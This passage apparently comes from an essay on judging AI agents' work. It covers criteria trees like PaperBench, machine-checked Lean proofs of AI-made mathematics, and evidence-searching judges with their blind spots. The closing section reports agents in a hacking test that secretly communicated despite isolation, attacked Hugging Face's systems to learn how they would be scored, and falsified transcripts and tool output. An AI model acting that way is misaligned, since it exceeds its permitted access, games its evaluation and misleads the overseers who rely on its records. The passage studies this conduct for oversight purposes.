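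In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 350 real code changes. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had flagged. Adding more of the surrounding code made them worse, even at finding problems that depended on it. All eight models did better with a 2,000-token prompt containing the changes and a summary than with a 2,500-token prompt that added information about the tests and how the code runs. Kumar attributes this to diluted attention in long contexts. But a million-token window could hold the longer prompt 400 times, so what the prompt included probably mattered more than its length.

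Very small pieces also have problems. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that hidden bugs were least common in changes to about ten files, and more common in changes to two or three files and in changes to 20 or more. The paper suggests that very small changes can give reviewers too little context to judge how files work together. The pattern is only a correlation, since small changes may differ in other ways, but it is a reason not to divide code as finely as possible.

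Claude's game-making program had a fault of this kind. The server had one address for reordering animation frames and another that accepted the number of a single frame. The builder had placed the frame-number address first, so the server tried to read "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error. A reviewer who read the code for each address separately would probably have approved both. The single agent's unplayable game had a similar fault in the connection between the characters and the part of the program that ran the game.

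An evaluator can find such faults by running the whole program, even if it reads the code in pieces, but it will find only those that its tests trigger. It also has to repeat old tests, because a later stage may break a feature that passed earlier. If each of ten stages had 27 criteria, and the evaluator repeated all the earlier ones every time, it would make 1,485 checks. A single review at the end would need only 270, but by then the builder might have worked for hours on top of a broken feature. The evaluator can reduce the work of frequent reviews by turning its checks into automatic tests, at least for criteria that a program can judge.

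## Judging research results: replications marked by criteria and proofs checked by machine

Research is hard to judge against a list of criteria because nobody knows in advance what the result should be. Evaluators can avoid this problem by having agents repeat research that people have already finished. In April 2025 OpenAI released *PaperBench*, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper's results, writing all the code itself.

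### A tree of criteria for each paper

The benchmark uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and each paper has its own criteria tree. The root is the goal of replicating the paper, the branches are its experiments and their parts, and the leaves are the pass-or-fail items. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. Some leaves cover whether the code implements a method correctly, some whether it ran, and some whether its output matches the paper's findings.

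Two research engineers drafted each tree, and OpenAI reviewed the draft over several rounds. One of the paper's original authors then checked it under a formal agreement. Each tree and its notes took many tens of hours to make, so at 50 hours each, the whole set would have taken 1,000.

A model judge marks each leaf in a separate request. It receives the paper, the notes, the leaf's requirement, the requirements above and beside it in the tree, and the relevant files from the agent's submission. If there is too much code to include, the judge first ranks the files and then sees only the top ten. *PaperBench* therefore divides the submission as well as the grading, and a judge may pass a leaf it should fail because the bug is in a file it didn't see.

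OpenAI tested the judge on replications that people had already marked. The best version used o3-mini and had an F1 score of 0.83 against the human marks. Among the agents attempting replications, the best used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0% on average. On three of the papers, people with a doctoral-level background in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Models have improved too much since then for these scores to describe current agents, but the marking scheme is still a good example of how a criteria tree works.

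### Scoring 30% for reproducing nothing

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every other node's score is the weighted mean of its children's scores. If child i has weight wᵢ and score sᵢ, the parent's score is

s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a small tree has three branches. Code has a weight of 2 and four equal leaves, three of which pass, so it scores 0.75. Execution has a weight of 3 and two equal leaves, one of which passes, so it scores 0.5. Matching the paper's results has a weight of 5, and none of its leaves pass. The replication's score is

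(2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.5 + 5 × 0) / (2 + 3 + 5) = 0.30

The agent scores 30% without reproducing a single result. With perfect code that always ran, it could have reached 50% and still reproduced nothing.

This is reasonable if the aim is to measure agents' progress. A score of zero would rate this agent the same as one that submitted an empty folder. But a score of 30% doesn't mean that the agent replicated 30% of the paper. An evaluator who wants to know whether the paper's findings hold up should look only at the results branch.

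Averaging also makes the scheme tolerant of a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge marks each leaf wrongly with probability e, whether the leaf deserves a pass or a fail. A replication with a true score of s then gets, on average,

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = s + e(1 − 2s)

If e is 10%, a true score of 30% becomes 34%. With 416 equally weighted leaves and independent errors, the random scatter around that figure is only about 1.5 percentage points. The gap between two agents shrinks by a fifth, but the better agent usually stays ahead, so a judge that makes hundreds of mistakes across a benchmark can still rank agents well.

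A weighted average score can't give much assurance about any single claim. Suppose the library's report contains 40 factual claims and an evaluator makes each one a leaf of equal weight. If 39 are true, the report scores 97.5%, even though the false one is its main point, that the new program takes half as long as the old one. Giving that claim more weight would help, but the evaluator has to know beforehand which claim matters most.

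### Writing the tree when the research is new

The leaves about results in *PaperBench* depend on the published papers. An engineer can require a replication to match a figure only if the figure already exists, so nobody can write such a leaf for an experiment that hasn't been done.

Criteria about method don't have this problem. Before the library's agent starts, someone can require it to time the old search program, test both programs with the same queries on the same machine, and say where in the record each figure in the report comes from. The last requirement would expose the false report, since the agent would have to cite a measurement of 120 milliseconds to support a claim of 180.

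Cost is a second obstacle. If a tree takes 50 hours to write and an expert costs $50 an hour, each new project needs $2,500 of work before the agent starts, compared with $160 for one pass through the library's trajectory. Models can draft criteria much faster. The builder and evaluator in Anthropic's game-making project agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor without human help.

However, a model that misunderstands a task will probably write criteria that repeat the misunderstanding, so work that meets all of them may still be wrong. Criteria written after the work is finished may cover what the agent did and omit what it should have done. A sensible compromise would be to automate the drafting and keep the last stage of OpenAI's procedure, in which someone who knows the research well checks the tree. That person would mainly look for missing leaves, which a judge working through the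 tree cannot notice.

### Why small checks add up in a proof

Mathematics has much less of this difficulty, because a program can check every step of a proof without expertise in the field. This has become important as AI proofs have outgrown what people can read quickly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), a post on a blog about the proof checker Lean, counted 722 papers in the collection OpenAI had released the month before.

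In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and physicists use it to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Nobody had shown that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026). At 800 tokens per page, it would nearly fill a million-token context window.

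In November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Matrices are grids of numbers, and the exponent, written ω, describes how the work of multiplying two of them grows with their size n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The paper is 111 pages, but the Lean proof and the theorems it relies on run to 257,771 lines. At 15 tokens per line, that is almost four million tokens.

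Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. A fairly small program called the kernel checks one theorem at a time, confirming that every inference follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already accepted. If any inference doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the theorem.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice a whole number. Its proof has four steps:

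1. Since a and b are even, there are whole numbers k and m such that a = 2k and b = 2m.
2. By substitution, a + b = 2k + 2m.
3. By the distributive law, an earlier theorem, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
4. Since k + m is a whole number, a + b is even by definition.

The kernel can check step 3 without looking at step 1. It needs only the exact statement of the distributive law, not its proof. When a later theorem uses the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even, the kernel needs only that statement, not the four steps that prove it. A theorem's statement therefore works like a summary that contains everything a later step may use. If each theorem follows from the ones before it, and the first ones follow from the axioms, then the last one follows from the axioms too.

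Segment judges had no such guarantee with the library's run, because nothing connected the 180 milliseconds in the report to the 120 measured at step 300. In a Lean proof, the later step would have to name the earlier result, and the kernel would reject the step because the two numbers differ. A reader doesn't have to remember the whole proof, because each step cites the earlier results it uses, however far back they are.

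### One wrong step is enough

A proof stands only if every inference holds. If vᵢ is 1 when step i is valid and 0 when it isn't, the verdict on a proof with n steps is

v = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

whereas a criteria tree takes a weighted mean. The matrix proof contains or depends on 95,910 declarations, which are mostly definitions and theorems. If one of them were invalid, a mean with equal weights would still give the proof 99.999%, although its conclusion might be false. A very small fault can be enough to ruin a proof. As Maier recounts, OpenAI withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry, none of which had a Lean proof, because of a sign error.

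This rule requires an extremely reliable checker. If a judge was wrong about one declaration in 100,000 and its errors were independent, it would get all 95,910 right only 38% of the time (0.99999⁹⁵⁹¹⁰). A kernel can be reliable enough because it applies the same few rules each time and doesn't weigh evidence. *PaperBench*'s judge was far less reliable, but it didn't need to meet this standard.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean has already had a soundness bug, which could let the kernel accept an invalid proof. Checking the proof with a second kernel, written by someone else in another language, reduces this risk because the same bug is unlikely to be in both. Go Check Yourself, a little-known website, rebuilt the proof of the matrix result and ran it through two kernels, one in C++ and one in Rust, and both accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness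 circuit bridge*, 2026). The audit also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so a model could not have cheated by adding the conclusion as an axiom, and that it never uses "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author skip a proof.

Running the check can itself take some effort. Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At 15 tokens per line, the proof is 195 million tokens long, nearly ten times the length of the library's run. The author put the code in an isolated environment because AI-generated code could in theory delete files, and the computer soon ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine from Anthropic with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. No model could have read the proof in one pass, but Lean's kernel is limited by computing power rather than a context window.

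### Proving the theorem that people meant

Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of 3 or more. An easy mistake when writing this in Lean is to let a, b and c be any natural numbers. That makes the statement false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed.

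That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone stated the theorem only for n = 3, a proof would compile, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name might think Lean had verified all of Fermat's Last Theorem.

OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who withheld it while they reviewed it. On 3 November the committee was comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written one. In its statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills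 theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

In the committee's view, a computer settles whether a proof like this is valid, and the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one OpenAI announced. No kernel could have found the weakness there, since every inference was correct. To find it, the committee needed to know what makes something a Yang–Mills theory. It in effect wrote missing criteria, a task that a criteria tree also leaves to experts.

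The committee concluded that a short, fixed delay before publication is valuable because it lets a result appear with an account of what it establishes. But many people had objected to the secrecy, and the committee decided that the physics community should set any such policy. The committee released OpenAI's remaining material the same day, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems.

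How much an expert has to read varies widely. For the matrix result, the statement is in a short file that Maier found readable. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the product of the two matrices. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the proof establishes exactly that statement. A reader who trusts the checkers can skip most of the other lines.

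For the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, the formal statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines that experts have not yet checked. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement draws on a library of over 250,000 lines. Only about 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, but Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups.

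The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right, according to Xena, is that the system managed to prove it. If one group's definition were wrong, the true group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof would compile. This argument doesn't cover an entry that accidentally matched too many groups, because that error would make the theorem easier to prove rather than false.

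Sometimes the Lean code covers less than the paper on purpose. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, describes a milder case, in which OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis. The hypothesis sets a lower limit on the time an algorithm needs to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem.

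| Result | Claim in the paper | What the Lean code proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication | The exponent is 9/4, and for every n from 2 up, the task needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions | The exponent is 9/4 for programs that don't divide |
| Exponential-time hypothesis | The hypothesis is false, with a specific bound on the new algorithm's running time | The hypothesis is false, with a slightly weaker bound |
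| Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960 | The conjecture is true in full | One corollary in the paper |

Leaving out division matters little, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that algorithms over infinite fields can avoid division without increasing the exponent. The weaker bound is also enough to refute the exponential-time hypothesis. But for Lech's conjecture, the Lean code gives no direct assurance about the main result. An evaluator who recorded only whether each paper came with a Lean proof would treat all three cases alike.

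### What the proof rests on

A Lean proof can't rely on an earlier theorem just by citing a paper, because the kernel has to check that theorem too or treat it as an axiom. *Go Check Yourself* found that a central theorem in the matrix paper cites two companion papers from OpenAI, while the Lean version proves the theorem without importing results from either. A mistake in those companion papers would therefore not affect the formal result.

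Douglas and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the Yang–Mills construction rests. A kernel can't detect this, because missing credit doesn't make a proof invalid. A judge of research needs to know, though, because a model could have reached the same theorem by inventing a new method or by completing a construction that others had nearly finished. Only a comparison with the earlier literature, which is outside both the proof and the trajectory, can distinguish the two.

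OpenAI acknowledged some of these shortcomings in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the October announcement of its collection, and promised to improve the citations, explanations and presentation in later releases. Better citations would make the comparison quicker, but a list the model wrote itself could still omit the paper that matters most.

### A result that nobody was looking for

Lean also doesn't indicate which theorems are important. In early December, the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found a major result in the matrix paper that OpenAI had not pointed out. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story from New Scientist.

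The result concerns element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. A Boolean circuit solves such problems with a network of simple logic gates. Researchers had proved only that the number of gates must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. The model needed a stronger bound for one stage of its matrix proof, and it proved that the number of gates must grow faster than this by a factor of a power of log n. Go Check Yourself then gave a Lean proof of the step from the special networks in OpenAI's paper to ordinary circuits.

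A criteria tree for the matrix paper would probably have had leaves for the upper bound, the lower bound and the different kinds of number system. It would not have had one for circuits that find repeated items, because nobody had asked for that result. A step-level judge would have marked the lemma as valid and gone on to the next step. Zamir and Williams found the result because they knew which questions had been open for half a century. Zamir also called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated".

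### Asking authors to explain their papers

Conference reviewers face this problem with papers by human authors too. The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI tools to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk, which would undermine one of the main purposes of a conference.

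Each person may be an author of at most five submissions. Submissions are public and name their authors, partly so that authors stand behind their work and reviewers can give the papers to language models without breaking confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it, but reviewers have to evaluate the work themselves. The previous two meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

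Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the problem, the result and the main ideas of the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author has to appear in the recording, and AI may help with the slides but not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members, far less than reading the papers closely would take.

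The video tests whether at least one person understands the result, which neither criteria nor a kernel can measure. It may help indirectly with weak statements, since an author who has to explain what a theorem means has a good reason to compare the formal version with the written one. It provides little evidence that the proof is correct, because a fluent speaker can explain a false theorem.

The rule could also be unfair. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), another post on the Computational Complexity blog, warns that judging papers by their videos could hurt people who aren't native speakers of English and strengthen unconscious biases. STOC calls the paper the main object of review, but its instructions also let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, so a paper with a correct and important theorem could be rejected.

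When a proof comes directly from a model, there may be no human author who can explain it, and other researchers have to work out the ideas afterwards. They did so quickly for the upper half of the matrix result, which OpenAI published in early October. Shpilka (2026) posted an explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, before the end of the month, and Rafael Pass found an independent proof.

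Other proofs have been harder to follow. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, his blog on theoretical computer science, Aaronson described how his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, reacted to OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked for many years towards proving. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and many of its citations irrelevant or confusing. To find out what one central component guaranteed, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which put the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. Lean's kernel can check the proof without gathering those claims, because each check names the statements it uses, but a person has to gather them to understand the proof.

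## Judges that search the record instead of reading it

Astra had to collect claims from all over a long paper before telling Moshkovitz what one component of the proof guaranteed. A judge that searches the record of an agent run does much the same, but nobody gives it a question. It has to decide which claims to check, where the evidence might be and when it has seen enough.

The survey by You and colleagues represents these decisions as a policy, a rule that chooses the judge's next action based on what the judge has gathered so far. A designer can write the whole sequence of checks in advance, or the judge can plan them after reading the task and revise the plan as results come in. Several judges that only vote on the same text don't meet the survey's definition of an agentic judge, because none of them gathers or checks anything new.

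### One judgment from start to finish

A searching judge might handle the library's run like this:

1. It reads the task and the agent's final report.
2. It lists the claims that matter most. One is that the new program takes 90 milliseconds per query, half as long as the old one's 180.
3. It searches the trajectory for timings of the old program and gets matches at steps 300 and 4,900.
4. It opens steps 295 to 305 and sees that the agent measured 120 milliseconds.
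5. It finds the old program in the agent's files, runs it and gets 121 milliseconds.
6. It rejects the claim, citing step 300 and its own measurement.

If the judge reads 20 steps for each claim, 40 claims take 3.2 million tokens. That costs about $26 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price, compared with $160 for reading the whole trajectory. The real cost would be higher, because the judge rereads its earlier findings at every turn.

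### What tools add to a judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with a benchmark of 55 small AI development tasks and 365 requirements, some of which depend on others. For example, a chart of the results can't be right if the program loaded the wrong data. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the searching judge agreed with people about 90% of the time, while ordinary model judges typically agree with them 60% to 70% of the time. The searching judge cost $30.58 and took about two hours, compared with $1,297.50 and 86.5 hours for human reviewers. But people had already written the requirements, so the judge had to find evidence but didn't have to work out what to check.

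*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is a larger test, with 516 agent runs on 155 tasks involving web research, files, databases and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the judge could inspect everything as the agent had left it. For web research, the judge could open the pages that the agent cited.

With these tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0% to 72.4%, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 64.5% to 77.3%. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1%. Raising the turn limit helped, especially when it was low to begin with, but more reasoning before each answer did not help consistently.

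The averages hide an important difference between two kinds of error. These are DeepSeek V3.2's error rates:

| Type of task | Good work rejected, without tools | Good work rejected, with tools | Bad work accepted, without tools | Bad work accepted, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad web research | 30% | 17% | 44% | 41% |
| Deep web research | 49% | 17% | 21% | 36% |
| Files | 30% | 9% | 50% | 49% |
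| Databases | 11% | 6% | 70% | 57% |
| Slides | 54% | 21% | 11% | 11% |
| Text documents | 25% | 17% | 39% | 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 28% | 21% | 33% | 19% |

In every row, tools made the judge better at recognizing good work. They did much less to stop it from accepting bad work, and on deep web research it accepted more with them. Even with tools, it passed about half of the failed file and database runs. F1 scores partly hide this problem. The error rates imply that 58 of the 129 file runs succeeded, so a judge that accepted every file run would still get an F1 of 62%. DeepSeek scored 60% without tools and 73% with them.

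The experiment also provides little information about the effect of length. The judges without tools could not see the files or web pages at all, so the improvement came from access to more evidence. When the text already contains the evidence, searching judges have no consistent advantage. On JudgeBench, a set of paired answers, You and colleagues report 66.7% for the best judge with agent-like methods and 67.7% for the best one without. Lù and colleagues' comparison on desktop recordings, in which search raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points, is better evidence that search helps with a long record.

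### A long record as data in a program

An ordinary search tool returns passages, which accumulate in the judge's context window until it has to summarize or drop some of them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by storing the input outside the window, as a variable in a Python program. The model starts with only the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. It then writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to other models or to further copies of the same system. It sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, writes more code, and stops when it has stored a final answer.

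For the library, the model could write a loop that sends each of the 5,000 steps to a cheaper model and asks which program the step timed and what the result was. The code could put the answers in a table and list any program with conflicting times. This method would find the 120 and the 180 after reading the trajectory once. Checking every pair of segments would take 39 times as much reading. The method works because a time is easy to extract exactly. A table would be less useful for judging whether the agent was right to abandon its first index, because that answer is harder to extract exactly.

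Zhang and colleagues tested the method on inputs of up to 11 million tokens, about 40 times GPT-5's context window of 272,000. The table shows GPT-5's scores on three of their tests, and the average cost per question where reported. In the first, the answer is spread over a few of 1,000 documents. In the second, the model must classify and count nearly every entry in a list, and in the third, it must compare nearly every pair of entries.

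| Method | Documents (6–11 million tokens) | Counting (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole input in one request | Too long | 44.0% ($0.14) | 0.1% ($0.16) |
| Repeated summarizing | 70.5% ($0.57) | 46.0% ($0.13) | 0.1% ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 94.0% | 52.0% | 4.8% |
| Input as a variable, no calls to other models | 88.0% ($0.44) | 36.0% ($0.37) | 43.9% ($0.69) |
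| Input as a variable, one level of calls | 91.3% ($0.99) | 56.0% ($0.43) | 58.0% ($0.33) |
| Input as a variable, three levels of calls | 92.0% ($0.51) | 58.0% ($0.51) | 76.0% ($0.39) |

The input for the pairs test would fit into GPT-5's window eight times over, but the model scored close to zero when it read the list directly. Splitting the work helped greatly even though the input was short. On the documents, an ordinary coding agent did at least as well, so most of the gain there probably came from being able to search a file. The summarizing method was also at a disadvantage because a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, wrote the summaries.

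Later tests were less favourable to recursion, the part of the method in which a model calls itself or other models. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple repeated the experiments in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026). GPT-5 scored 86.0% on the documents with recursive calls and 89.7% without them. On inputs that fit in the context window, recursion often did worse than reading the text directly. They got better results by having the model search eight times independently. Their system keeps the searches that reach the most common answer, then picks one using the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. This raised the score on the documents to 92.4% with recursive calls and 94.6% without them.

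Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried two other models on 20 questions per test. One level of calls raised DeepSeek V3.2's score on counting from 0% to 42.1%, but the model had scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% to 60.0%. A second level of calls made both models worse. When DeepSeek only had to find one phrase in a long text, two levels of calls cut its accuracy from 100% to 70% and increased the average time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Newer models probably write better search programs but may need them less.

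Recursive language models largely follow the approach of OpenAI's 2021 program for summarizing novels, except that the model chooses the pieces at run time. OpenAI's program cut every novel into passages of about the same size, regardless of the question. A recursive model can cut the text to suit the question and try again if the first attempt fails. It can also store exact values in variables, so figures don't have to be carried through several rounds of summarizing.

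Choosing the pieces well is difficult, however. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of connected parts. It solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it chose how to divide the problems, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to divide them. On the mathematical problems, it scored 26.0% alone, 5.6% when it chose the divisions itself, and 32.0% with the hints.

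### What experts decide before the search

*From Scores to Process Evidence* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes Automated Information Triage, a method for reviewing long agent runs. Experts first decide what claim the evaluation should support, what counts as success, and which milestones and products to look for. Programs called scanners then go through the transcript and the products, and model judges add their assessments. The result is an account of the run that identifies the main decision points and links each piece of evidence to its source.

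*Transect*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar design. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrated it on a research project by Claude Opus 4.7, which had to develop and test a method for detecting harmful changes in a model's input data, then write a paper about it. The run generated almost 13 million tokens. A model judge gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs a label such as debugging, designing experiments or writing up. It did this five times, and all five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. The report puts these labels on a timeline with token use, messages from the human operator and the launch of helper agents.

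The judge labelled only two outputs as forming hypotheses, compared with 56 as reflecting. A reviewer who reads the final paper could easily miss this difference, but it is obvious in the timeline. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or the judge may have missed some that the agent formed while doing something else, because it could give each output only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent.

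A judge can also label every turn on the timeline without examining most of the record. Helper agents generated 89% of the tokens, and *Transect* classified these agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did.

Both methods leave the conclusions to people, though a reviewer who reads only the linked passages lets the software choose the evidence. Five matching labels show that a judge is consistent, but someone has to compare them with an expert's labels to find out whether they are right. ICML's abstract lists as open questions whether such signals are valid, whether they carry over to other tasks, and where helping a reviewer turns into automated judgment.

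### Evidence that nobody opened

A searching judge bases its verdict only on what it has gathered. If two runs differ only in steps it never opens, it cannot tell them apart, just as Mohammadi's outcome-only judge could not tell faulty runs from clean ones. When a verdict mentions no problem with the borrowers' records, the judge may have checked them and found none, or it may never have opened them.

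A judge can miss evidence simply because its search term doesn't match the wording in the record. If the library's agent had logged the old program's time as 0.12 seconds, a search for "milliseconds" would not have found it. The judge may also look only in the places the agent's own work cites. In one *AJ-Bench* example, an agent had to list every date from 2024 in a set of files. The judge opened three of the files cited in the list, confirmed that they contained such dates, and then checked the order of the entries. These checks could expose a wrong entry, but they could miss a date the agent had left out, because it might be in a file the list didn't cite.

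A judge can also open the right file and still fail to check the relevant part. In another example, an agent had to fix a program in which one layer of a neural network had the wrong input size, but the agent changed something else. The judge read the whole file and traced the effects of that change at length, but never checked the size of the layer. Shi and colleagues attribute most of DeepSeek's errors to misread tool output or faulty reasoning. They attribute a smaller share, from almost none to about 22% depending on the type of task, to checks the model should have made and didn't.

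Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, measured how having a record of the agent's actions affects a judge's search. Their judge looked for harm in the files and other traces that agents had left behind. With the same model, tools and limit on effort, it made an average of 18.5 evidence checks per run without the record and 7.4 with it. The judge with the record still caught slightly more of the harmful runs, 69% compared with 64%, probably because some harm was visible only in the record. Two separate judges, one for the record and one for the traces, caught 77% when an alarm from either counted. Their false alarms were about as common as those of the judge that had both, and they cost about 1.7 times as much.

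Some systems narrow the search. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failed coding runs, a model first guesses from the test and the error message which phase of the run went wrong, and the investigating agent starts there. This helps the agent stay focused in a long record, but if the guess is wrong, the agent may find a plausible but wrong cause.

One remedy is to require the judge to cover every step. The judge's own log shows which steps it opened, so a program can list the rest and make the judge ask at least one question about each. This can be slow. *MemTrace* (2026), which presents a method for finding the first operation that caused a failure in a model's memory system, tried reading the whole log in chunks while updating a set of notes, but this was too slow and performed poorly. For another comparison, it put the log into a single request but had to cut it to the last 600,000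 tokens, so the judge could not have found the first faulty operation if it came earlier.

Reading a random sample of the unopened steps takes less work and doesn't depend on the judge's expectations. But like random checks on summaries, it would probably miss a fault confined to a single step, such as the copying of the borrowers' records.

Several independent searches are more likely than one to find a single step, but the benefit depends on how the evaluator combines their results. If each search has a 20% chance of finding the copied records, at least one of eight will find them 83% of the time, but a majority will find them only about 1% of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues keep the most common answer, which suits a question with one right answer, but an evaluator looking for faults should follow up every fault that any search reports.

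The overlap between searches can also give a rough idea of what they all missed. Ecologists use the same principle to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If two searches are independent, the number of faults that both miss should be about

(found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

Across their three test environments, Setia and colleagues had 127 cases of harm on which both judges gave a verdict. Both judges caught 66 of them, 33 were caught only by the judge of the traces, and 10 were caught only by the judge of the record. The formula predicts that both would miss 33 × 10 / 66 = 5 cases. Both actually missed 18, so the two judges tended to miss the same cases.

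## Reading 1,300 transcripts after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's systems, most of them looking for information about how their work would be scored.

The inquiry that followed was a much harder test of judging at scale than any benchmark. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to establish what the agents had done and why. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long,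 and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

If the average transcript had five million tokens, the whole set had 6.5 billion, or 325 times as many as the library's run. A person would need about 160 working years to read it. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so models could read the whole set in about 16 minutes.

### Twelve sweeps

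GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the reading. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or helping other agents with no benefit to the helper. In each sweep, the model read each run one context window at a time. It listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained them, and rated each from 1 to 5 for importance.

An analysis agent, also built on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It searched some transcripts for more detail, sometimes sent helper agents to read a full transcript, and wrote up its conclusions. The method therefore combined a fixed division of the record with layered summaries and judges that could search it.

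The investigators read the write-ups, many of the messages, and passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents picked most of those passages, the investigators chose some at random, and OpenAI's researchers pointed out others. But the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators didn't have time to read much of the final analysis from three of the sweeps.

Some of the results came with known problems:

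| Behaviour | Result | Known problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest in falsifying transcripts | At least 20% of agents | Earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50% |
| Falsified tool output | At least 96 transcripts | The sweep missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways |
| Thoughts of alerting people | 10 passages, and no agent acted on the thought | Only three to six of the passages were real examples |
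| Deception of people | A few fairly weak examples | The sweep could have missed rare but more serious ones |

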